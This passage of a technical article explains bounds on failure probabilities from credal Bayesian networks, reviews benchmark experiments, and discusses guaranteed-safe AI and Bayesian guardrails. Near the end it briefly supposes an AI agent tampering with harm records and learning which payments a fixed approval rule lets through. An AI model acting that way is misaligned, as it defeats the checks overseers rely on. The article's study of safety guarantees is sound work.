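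Splitting credal sets should also tighten the bound, although this is inferred from parameter lifting and is not a published result for CUB. Suppose we divide the symptom rate for s3 into two ranges, from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.8. With the order S, R, V, T, the bound is 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.06 for the first range and 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.06 for the second. Every allowed environment falls into one of these ranges, so 0.06 is a valid bound for the whole family, and the hospital with a limit of 6% could now rely on the rule. With four ranges the bound would be 0.055, and each further halving of the ranges would halve the remaining gap.

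Each range needs only one more upward pass and no new compilation. Lower bounds can reduce the work further. In the example with the uncertain test, CLB has found an environment with a failure probability of 0.062. With the order S, R, V, T, splitting the symptom rate gives these bounds:

| Symptom rate for s3 | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.060 | Stop, because 0.062 is already known to occur |
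| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.061 | Stop for the same reason |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.065 | Split again if necessary |

Three ranges are enough to show that the maximum lies between 0.062 and 0.065, instead of between 0.062 and 0.074. This is the branch-and-bound approach da Rocha and Cozman favoured for complex networks, with CUB supplying the upper bounds. But halving the ranges of 20 uncertain rows gives more than a million combinations, so the analyst would have to split only the few rows that matter most.

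Splitting could also restore links between rows that a credal Bayesian network can't express. Salmani and Katoen allow several tables to share a parameter, for example when a person takes the same kind of test twice. In the earlier example where doctors start to record milder complaints, the highest probability of unneeded treatment was 0.288 when the symptom rates for the two mild strains varied independently and 0.216 when they were linked. Splitting the linked rates' shared movement into four equal ranges, and treating the rows as independent within each, would lower the bound from 0.288 to 0.234 with the order S, V, R, T. This too is an inference, and it requires the modeller to be confident that the rates move together.

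The merging step of the big-step transformation helps less, because a row never appears twice in the same term. Moving uncertain choices ahead of known ones is more promising, and is sometimes possible even when the original arrows seem to rule it out. Suppose age affects a disease, the disease affects symptoms, and only the symptom rates are uncertain. A topological order must put age first, so the relaxation lets the symptom rate depend on age. But the rows for age and disease are exact, so an analyst can use Bayes' rule to reverse the arrow between them without changing the joint distribution, and then put symptoms before age.

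The order can then be disease, symptoms, age, with only one symptom node for each value of the disease. The bound for this network would be exact by the theorem of Wijk and colleagues. But the reversed arrow no longer points from cause to effect, so the modeller could not use the new network to study a shift in the age distribution.

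## What have the experiments shown?

In principle, CUB's bound can be almost 1 above the true maximum, so its tightness on ordinary networks has to be measured. Wijk and colleagues tested the bound on CREPO, a public benchmark of small credal networks for which exact answers are often available, and on hepar2, the liver-disease network, with a decision function added.

### The CREPO benchmark

Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, describe 378 randomly generated networks, each with at most ten variables that take two or three values. They kept the networks small so that exact inference would be quick.

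Each credal set was made by drawing distributions uniformly at random until the set had the required number of vertices, between two and six. The resulting sets are often wide. For a two-valued variable, two random draws give an interval with an average width of a third.

The queries are one ordinary and one conditional probability, chosen to involve as much of the network as possible. The ordinary query usually concerns a variable without children. None of the networks contains a decision function.

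Wijk and colleagues report 960 queries on 377 of these networks, on average more than two per network. They refer readers to the repository for the full list of queries but don't explain how they treated the conditional ones, which CUB doesn't bound directly.

An exact method, credal variable elimination, was run first with 16 gigabytes of memory. It answered 768 of the 960 queries and ran out of memory on the other 192. Those 192 queries are called hard, and their results are reported separately.

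The table shows each method's average distance from a reference value, which is the exact maximum for the first group, CUBmax's bound for the hard queries, and CUB's bound for hepar2. Where a cell contains two times, the second is the compilation time.

| Method | 768 queries with exact answers | 192 hard queries | hepar2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact elimination | 0 (626 ms) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
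| ApproxLP (lower bound) | −0.0523 (384 ms) | −0.0529 (1,154 ms) | Out of memory |
| CLB (lower bound) | −0.0432 (46 + 6 ms) | −0.0742 (65 + 6 ms) | −0.0917 (429 + 287 s) |
| CUB (upper bound) | +0.0018 (2 + 6 ms) | +0.0220 (2 + 6 ms) | 0 (4 + 287 s) |
| CUBmax (lowest of 30 upper bounds) | +0.0015 (209 + 618 ms) | 0 (231 + 618 ms) | No result |

### Queries with an exact answer

On the 768 queries, CUB's bound is on average only 0.0018 above the true maximum. CUB takes 8 ms including compilation, nearly 80 times faster than the exact method. CUBmax reduces the average gap to 0.0015, but its 30 compilations bring the total to 827 ms. That is longer than exact inference takes, so trying many orders makes little sense for these queries.

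This is good evidence that the relaxation usually adds little error on small networks without a decision function. It is weaker evidence about any single network, because Wijk and colleagues report only averages. If 14 of the 768 bounds were too high by 0.1 and all the others were exact, the average gap would also be 0.0018. A gap of that size is negligible if the true maximum probability is 0.3, but it adds more than a third to a maximum of 0.005.

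The lack of a decision function probably helps, since the tying constraints in the treatment network arose only because of the decision.

The finding that CLB gives better lower bounds than ApproxLP is doubtful until someone resolves a discrepancy in ApproxLP's reported errors. ApproxLP's average error in that comparison was −0.0523, but Cabañas and Antonucci also tested it on CREPO and found a root-mean-square error of 0.0058. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average error, so on the same results it would be at least nine times as high. The two evaluations must therefore differ in their queries, settings or definition of error. CUB's distance from the exact answers doesn't depend on this comparison.

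Wijk and colleagues also left out a promising alternative method for computing the lower bound. Cabañas and Antonucci speed up exact elimination by repeatedly replacing the two closest vertices of a set with their midpoint until at most k vertices remain. The reduced set lies inside the original one, so the result is a lower bound on the maximum. With k = 10, the method was 87 times faster than exact elimination, with a root-mean-square error of 0.0011. With k = 5, it was 147 times faster, with an error of 0.0045. If these figures carry over to the 768 queries, this method and CUB together would usually locate the maximum to within a few thousandths.

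### The hard queries

An analyst has little need for a bound when the exact method finishes in under a second. The 192 hard queries are closer to the intended use, but nobody knows their true maxima. The reference value for them is therefore CUBmax's bound, which may be too high.

The results still limit the average gap between CUB's bound and the true maximum. CUB's bound is on average 0.0220 above CUBmax's, which is never below the true maximum. CUB's average gap is therefore at least 0.0220, about 12 times its average gap on the easier queries. ApproxLP's lower bounds are never above the true maximum and are on average 0.0529 below CUBmax's bounds. CUBmax's average gap is therefore at most 0.0529, and CUB's is at most 0.0220 + 0.0529 = 0.0749.

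CUBmax may be much closer than that. It would be almost exact if ApproxLP were 0.0523 below the truth on the hard queries, as it was on the easier ones, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error.

The choice of order matters more for these harder queries. Trying 30 orders lowers the average bound by 0.0220, compared with 0.0003 for the easier queries, and still takes less than a second on networks of this size. When a failure probability is near a safety limit, lowering the bound by 0.0220 can change whether the function passes.

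### A network with 70 variables

The hepar2 network has 70 variables. Wijk and colleagues found no published credal sets for it apart from those in the 2021 work, so they let every parameter move by 0.1. This is a large change for a rare event, since a symptom with a probability of 0.02 could become six times as common, while one with a probability of 0.5 could change by only a fifth. They averaged the results over 100 random queries.

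With 16 gigabytes of memory, only CUB and CLB produced results. The exact method and ApproxLP ran out of memory even without the decision function. Compilation took almost five minutes, and CUB then took 4 seconds.

CLB's lower bound was on average 0.0917 below CUB's bound, so the experiments don't show that CUB's bound is tight. That range is too wide for many decisions. For example, if a hospital's limit is 0.10 and the two bounds are 0.05 and 0.14, the hospital can't tell whether the decision function meets the limit.

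Either bound could account for most of this range. Wijk and colleagues stopped CLB after 100 steps. It ran for 429 seconds, about as long as 100 passes through the circuit take, so each step seems to have tested a single change. A network with 70 variables has at least 70 rows, and usually many more, so 100 tests may leave most of the alternatives untried. On the other hand, every row of the environment is uncertain in this test, so the relaxation can use conflicting values in many places.

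A longer search would help distinguish the two explanations. At about 4 seconds per step, 1,000 steps would take a little over an hour per query. Trying 30 orders would also help, but compiling them alone would take about 2.4 hours at the reported speed, and each circuit would have to fit in memory.

### Tests with a few free variables

Wang and colleagues had found much smaller gaps a year earlier between the circuit's upper bound and the lower bound from their local search. Some of their tests used the same network. They let the rows of the conditional probability tables vary for a few chosen variables, and they included a classifier in every test. Each run of either algorithm took at most a few seconds.

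These are some of the results, with the failure probability before any change in the third column:

| Network and free variables | Failure event | Before | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance: car model, cushioning | False negative | 0.0245 | 0.1181 | 0.1276 | 0.0095 |
| insurance: six variables | False negative | 0.0245 | 0.3275 | 0.3433 | 0.0158 |
| win95pts: nine variables | False negative | 0.2106 | 0.2163 | 0.2191 | 0.0028 |
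| hepar2: seven variables | False negative | 0.0367 | 0.1029 | 0.1029 | 0 |
| child: three variables | False positive | 0.1629 | 0.2762 | 0.3069 | 0.0307 |
| andes: eight variables | False negative | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0027 | 0.0013 |

The paper's main results cover false negatives in three networks, with gaps from 0 to 0.0158. The appendix adds false positives and two more networks, for a total of 34 comparisons. The largest gap is 0.0307, for false positives in the child network, which models illness in newborn babies.

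The two bounds agree to the reported precision in 13 of the 34 comparisons, which proves that both are exact in those cases. Four of these are uninformative because the changes had no effect on the failure probability. The other nine are the best evidence that the bound can be exact when the network contains a decision function.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is most useful when compared with the effect of the shift. With six free variables in the insurance network, the probability of a false negative rises from 0.0245 to at least 0.3275, so a gap of 0.0158 hardly affects the conclusion. For the andes network, the gap is only 0.0013, but the search found no change that made false negatives more common, while the upper bound allows their probability to nearly double. An analyst therefore can't tell whether the shift is harmless.

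Wang and colleagues also tested structural interventions by letting the car model and the cushioning in the insurance network depend on many additional variables. This raised the upper bound from 0.1276 to 0.1297, while the lower bound stayed at 0.1181. The new upper bound matches the 13.0% bound in the insurance case study, so the true worst case there is probably between 11.8% and 13.0%.

On hepar2, the largest gap in 2021 was 0.00035, while the average gap in 2022 was 0.0917. The 2021 gaps were probably smaller because most rows were known, and known rows add nothing to the looseness. But the queries and the lower-bound searches also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed. A direct test would start with the 2021 queries and make more rows uncertain in stages.

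The descriptions of the 2021 tests also contain an error. The appendix lists alcoholism as the only free variable in two different tests on hepar2, but the highest probabilities of a false positive are 0.2408 and 0.9041, so at least one of the lists must be wrong.

### What nobody has tested

In all of these experiments, the environment's network is the ground truth. Wang and colleagues trained some classifiers on the networks and built others from the networks' probabilities. Neither research group computed a bound from one population's data and then checked whether the failure rate in another population stayed below it. The results therefore show how tight the bounds are when the model is correct.

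Neither group tested an incorrect graph, for example by hiding a common cause from the modeller and measuring how often failures exceeded the bound. All variables were discrete. Wijk and colleagues used random or uniformly widened credal sets instead of intervals from real studies. The classifiers had at most 16 inputs, and none was a neural network or a random forest.

The comparisons also include no other method that gives an upper bound. ApproxLP and CLB give lower bounds, so the experiments can't show whether another relaxation, or a branch-and-bound search stopped early, would give a tighter guarantee in the same time.

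### Work since 2022

A search of the preprint server arXiv for work from June 2022 to October 2026 found no independent replication of these experiments, no use of CUB on a deployed system and no faster successor. The search may have missed such work, especially if it was published elsewhere.

The benchmark seems to have changed little. Cabañas and Antonucci planned to add harder tasks, but the latest release of their Python tool in piwheels' package listing, *crepobenchmark* (2021), is from 29 July 2021. The networks are in a separate repository, so they could have changed without a new release of the tool.

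The later paper *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting Exactly with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) presents a solver for a related class of problems, which combine logical clauses with limits on probabilities. The solver assigns values to variables one at a time. After each assignment, it bounds the relevant probabilities with one pass through a circuit, and it backtracks if a limit can no longer be met. This resembles the suggestion to use CUB inside a branch-and-bound search, but the solver treats all probabilities as fixed, so it would need changes to handle credal sets.

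*Learning to Bound* (2026) trains a neural network to predict upper bounds within milliseconds, and these can also be used in branch-and-bound. The network bounds the probability of the most likely complete setting of the variables, not of a failure event. After calibration on examples, the bounds are very likely but not certain to be valid, so a search that relies on them can occasionally discard the true maximum.

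The belief-function method of Sangalli and colleagues gives guaranteed bounds for credal networks, but they didn't compare it with CUB. CUB's bound would be exact on the chains they tested, because each row appears at only one sum node, which leaves no tying constraints to drop.

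## When can the guarantee be trusted for a deployed system?

The experiments measured how close CUB's bound comes to the true maximum inside a given model. Anyone who deploys a decision function also needs the model to match the world. Wijk and colleagues attach one explicit condition to their bound, that all parameters lie within the credal sets, and the set-up adds others. In full, the guarantee is a conditional statement. The failure event has at most the stated probability if

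- the graph includes every link that matters,
- every true row lies in its credal set,
- the rows can vary independently of one another,
- the variables and their categories capture what matters, and
- the encoded decision function is the one in use.

If one of these conditions fails, the algorithm still returns a number, and nothing about the number looks wrong.

### A missing link

Suppose a company owns many buildings, each with a smoke detector and a heat detector. The alarm sounds if either detector reacts, and the failure event is a fire without an alarm. Each building has at most a 1% chance of a fire in a given year, and each detector misses at most 10% of fires. The analyst draws an arrow from fire to each detector and none between the detectors. The bound is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 building in 10,000 per year.

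Unknown to the analyst, both detectors depend on the same power circuit, which is down 4% of the time. When the circuit is working, each detector misses 5% of fires. Each therefore misses 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.8% of fires overall, which is within its credal set. But both miss the same fire with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05² = 4.24%, so the true failure probability is 0.000424. This is more than four times the guaranteed maximum, although every row lies in its set.

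The relaxation covers some added arrows, but it doesn't help here. It allows the heat detector's miss rate to depend on the smoke detector only if the rate stays at or below 10%, and the heat detector misses 48% of the fires that the smoke detector misses.

Only testing the detectors together would reveal this. According to the model, both detectors miss the same fire at most 1% of the time, so the chance of four or more double misses in 100 test fires is at most about 2%. At the true rate, about four would be expected.

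The analyst can then add a node for the power supply. If power cuts affect at most 6% of fires and the detectors keep their old limits, the bound rises to 0.01 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.000694. The 6% has to include cuts that the fire itself causes. An analyst who suspects a shared cause but can't name it could instead leave the heat detector's row completely free, which gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001. This bound holds however the two detectors depend on each other.

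A wrong graph can also produce environments that couldn't exist. In an example from Thams and colleagues, a modeller changes how often sick and healthy patients get a laboratory test but holds fixed the distribution of age given disease and testing. The new testing policy then alters the patients' ages in the model, which no real policy could do. It therefore helps to have an expert check the worst environment that a search finds for impossible side effects.

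### Rows that leave their sets

In the treatment example, an outbreak could raise the prevalence of the severe strain, s3, to 0.15. The rule misses half of the patients with this strain, so the probability of a missed treatment would be 0.075, above both the loose bound of 0.07 and the exact maximum of 0.05.

Routine records would hardly show the change. With the other rows at their central values, the share of patients treated would rise only from about 26% to 27%, and a small change in symptoms could have the same effect. The health service would have to use a slower method to identify the strain in a random sample of patients. If 5% of a sample of 600 have s3, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives 95% confidence that the prevalence is at most 10%.

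If each environment's rows lie in their sets, links between rows can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The bound can fail when the sets describe an average over different environments, as with the two hospitals whose test and symptom rates differed in opposite directions. Seasons could have the same effect within one hospital. An analyst can check for this by estimating each row separately for every site and month. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error explains, the sets have to contain the rows for every site and month, or the network has to include site and month as variables.

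### Categories that hide the harm

In the insurance case study, a failure occurs when the classifier expects a customer to be cheap but the customer costs more than a thousand per claim. A claim for 1,001 and a claim for a million count equally, so if accidents become no more frequent but ten times as expensive, the bound can still hold while the company goes bankrupt. The company could add a category for very large claims and bound its probability separately.

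The treatment network has a similar gap. Its failure event covers patients for whom the rule withholds treatment, but not those who should receive the drug and don't because the pharmacy has run out. A hospital can look for such gaps by sampling patients who came to harm and checking whether the failure event covers each one.

Broad categories can also make a row unstable. If "adult" covers everyone from 18 to 90, the row for accidents given "adult" changes whenever the age mix changes, even if people of each age drive as before. Splitting the category and comparing the new rows shows whether this matters.

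### The function in use

The deployed function can differ from the encoded one because somebody retrained the classifier, or because the software handles a blank field differently from the encoding. Such differences are easy to test for when the inputs are discrete. An engineer can run every input setting through the deployed software, compare the outputs with the encoded function, and repeat the test after each update. The treatment rule has only four input settings, and even a classifier with 16 two-valued inputs has only 65,536.

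People may also override the output. If doctors decide against up to 10% of the treatments that the rule recommends, the analyst can replace the exact rows of the decision node with credal sets that allow this. With the order S, V, R, T (strain, symptoms, test, treatment), the bound on missed treatments rises from 0.05 to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055. The new bound holds even if doctors override the rule more often for some strains than others, as long as the rate never exceeds 10% for any combination of strain, test result and symptoms.

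### Acting on the two bounds

If the conditions are credible, the decision depends on where the accepted limit lies relative to the lower and upper bounds, which were 0.062 and 0.074 in the example with the uncertain test.

| Accepted share of missed treatments | Position of the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Above the upper bound | Deploy |
| 7% | Between the bounds | Refine the bounds, collect data or restrict use |
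| 6% | Below the lower bound | Reject |

Refinement is enough to meet the 7% limit, since splitting the symptom rate into three ranges already lowered the upper bound to 6.5%. It makes sense to try refinement before a new study, because it takes only computing time, while a study can take months.

A rejection applies to the decision function and the family of environments together. The search for a lower bound produces a specific environment, here one in which the test detects 30% of severe cases and 80% of those patients have symptoms. If new evidence rules out a detection rate that low, the analyst can narrow the family and recompute the bounds. Narrowing it only because the result was unwelcome would make the guarantee worthless.

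The analyst can find out which data to collect by shrinking one credal set at a time and recomputing the bound. Suppose the owner of the buildings accepts up to 6 fires without an alarm per 10,000 buildings a year. The bound with the power supply included is 6.9, which is also the exact maximum in this small network.

| Limit that the analyst halves | Bound per 10,000 buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
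| Fires, from 1% to 0.5% | 3.5 |
| Power cuts, from 6% to 3% | 4.0 |
| Smoke detector's misses, from 10% to 5% | 6.5 |
| Heat detector's misses, from 10% to 5% | 6.5 |

Studying the detectors would waste money, because halving both of their limits still leaves a bound of 6.2, which is too high. Evidence that power cuts affect at most 5% of fires would lower the bound to 5.95, which is just enough. The smaller sets should be used only for planning until the data confirm them. Each trial needs only one more pass through the circuit.

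This procedure can mislead in two ways. First, the best row to study may matter only in combination with another. The maximum probability of any wrong treatment decision was 0.338. Fixing the symptom rate of either mild strain at its central value leaves this unchanged, because the other mild strain still produces the same maximum. Fixing both lowers it to 0.257. If fixing a single row doesn't lower the maximum, the analyst should try pairs.

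The upper bound may also respond to a row that has no effect on the true maximum. For missed treatments, the true maximum is 0.05 whatever the symptom rate of s3. With the order S, R, V, T, fixing that rate lowers the upper bound from 0.07 to 0.05, but changing the circuit's order gives the same improvement without any data, so the drop doesn't justify a study of these patients. If fixing a row lowers the upper bound but leaves the lower bound unchanged, the row may have no effect on the true maximum.

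Restricting use is often the easiest solution. With the better order, the bound on missed treatments is half the highest allowed prevalence of s3. A hospital that accepts a bound of 6% can therefore use the rule wherever the prevalence is at most 12%, and state that condition in its instructions.

### Images, text and the lack of an agreed graph

The guarantee assumes a decision function with a few discrete inputs and an environment that experts can draw as a Bayesian network. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, and nobody can write a conditional probability table that covers every possible image.

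One way around this is to leave the images out of the network and model only their attributes, as Thams and colleagues did in an experiment with a gender classifier. The classifier's output then has an uncertain row of probabilities for each combination of attributes. For example, tests might show that a classifier misses a disease in at most 15% of affected patients X-rayed on one type of scanner and 40% of those X-rayed on another. If at most half of all patients go to the worse scanner and at most 10% of the patients at either have the disease, the probability of a missed case is at most 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.0275.

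This bound is weaker than one for an exactly encoded function, because it relies on assumed miss rates for future images. A software update to a scanner could raise those rates. The approach also needs a list of the attributes that affect the classifier's errors. Such a list is plausible for X-rays of one disease, but much less so for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

### Guaranteed safe AI

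Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee that has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

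The credal approach has the same three parts on a small scale: the network, the failure event and the upward pass through the circuit. It also fits the formal definition, in which a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and a footnote gives credal sets as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and put a method that gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. They rank world models from 0 to 5 and put a causal model that experts have fully audited at level 3.

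Sets of distributions are especially useful for modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification for each one. A completely free row in a credal network does this for a single variable by allowing any distribution over its values.

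The proposal also covers the case where the world model is wrong. Monitors would check the model's assumptions while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup would take over if an assumption failed. A backup is needed because switching the system off is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car. A hospital could use the same arrangement and refer patients to a specialist whenever its samples show too much of the severe strain.

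The proposal is a research agenda, and its examples are much simpler than the systems it is meant for. The treatment network has three variables and a decision, while the world model for an AI system that diagnoses disease would cover human physiology and the environmental causes of illness.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

If experts can't agree on one model, a system could keep many and rely on the most pessimistic of those that remain plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for AI agents, which choose actions by themselves. Each model, or theory, is a complete account of how the data arise and gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with the data. A guardrail then blocks actions whose risk is too high.

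The main result for changing environments uses a set of plausible theories. To build this set, the system goes through the theories from most to least probable, adding up their probabilities. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the running total, which includes that theory's own probability. A made-up example with four theories shows how this works.

| Theory | Current probability | Probability of harm |
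|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Weighting each theory by how likely it is gives an average probability of harm of 0.06. With α = 0.05, the set contains A, B and C, so the bound is 0.30. With α = 0.01, it also contains D, and the bound is 0.90.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. With 1,024 initially equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, so the system has to account for even very improbable theories.

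In one experiment, a simulated agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times and tried to earn high rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent had 1,024 theories about the rewards. When the guardrail's parameter α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk.

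The risk limit for a single action also has to be strict. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a 10% limit.

This method relaxes the requirement for a single correct graph, but one of the theories still has to be right. In the building example, if no theory includes the shared power circuit, even the most pessimistic one may understate the risk. Unlike a credal network's family, the set is a list of complete theories. Taking the maximum over 1,024 of them is easy, but a realistic list would be far too long to check one by one. Bengio and colleagues list finding a cautious theory as an open problem, along with estimating the theories' probabilities and correcting for errors in those estimates.

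They also discuss a version of the category problem specific to agents, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If the agent tampers with the records, the wrong theory fits better. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until the first failure. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

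### What the critics dispute

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises the idea of a sufficiently accurate world model, including in proposals that need to predict biological effects. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, want a system that screens genetic sequences and keeps the risk of harmful uses below a stated limit. According to the talk, such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of human RNA does.

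Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model and give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee suitably weaker. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

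The last reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be low enough to use. A model that accurately represents uncertainty about biology might not rule out harm from most sequences. A guardrail using that model would then block nearly everything, as it does when α is close to 0. Small chances of error also accumulate over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system proven safe within the model is then safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

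The argument from dangerous AI systems is weaker still. An attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every output the system might produce. Even if an AI system has an accurate model of the world, people may be unable to inspect that model.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to help companies and governments that don't trust one another, because each can check the proof. Anyone could also check the calculation behind a CUB bound, but checking it wouldn't show that the rows are right or that the encoded function is the one running on the company's servers. Outsiders would still need access to data and equipment to verify those.

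The talk is more favourable to formally verified software, but argues that it doesn't replace work on AI safety and that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by an advocate, also from FAR.AI, describes an automated method that extracts a program from a trained neural network and then proves the program correct. The speaker acknowledges that the example, a network that adds numbers, is a toy. The speaker nevertheless concludes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling medicines without them is.

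Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry about cost by arguing that developers can reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. This is partly true of credal networks. The analyst can reuse the environment's graph and credal sets for the next decision function, but has to compile a new circuit.

They add that partial successes would be valuable even if the most ambitious plans fail, and give the example of machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A credal network could similarly provide a guarantee for one part of a larger AI system. For instance, a bank might let an AI agent prepare payments but use a fixed rule with a few discrete inputs to decide which ones need human approval. The bank could bound the probability that a fraudulent payment gets past the rule without modelling the agent's text, provided the credal sets allow for the possibility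 that the agent learns which payments the rule lets through.
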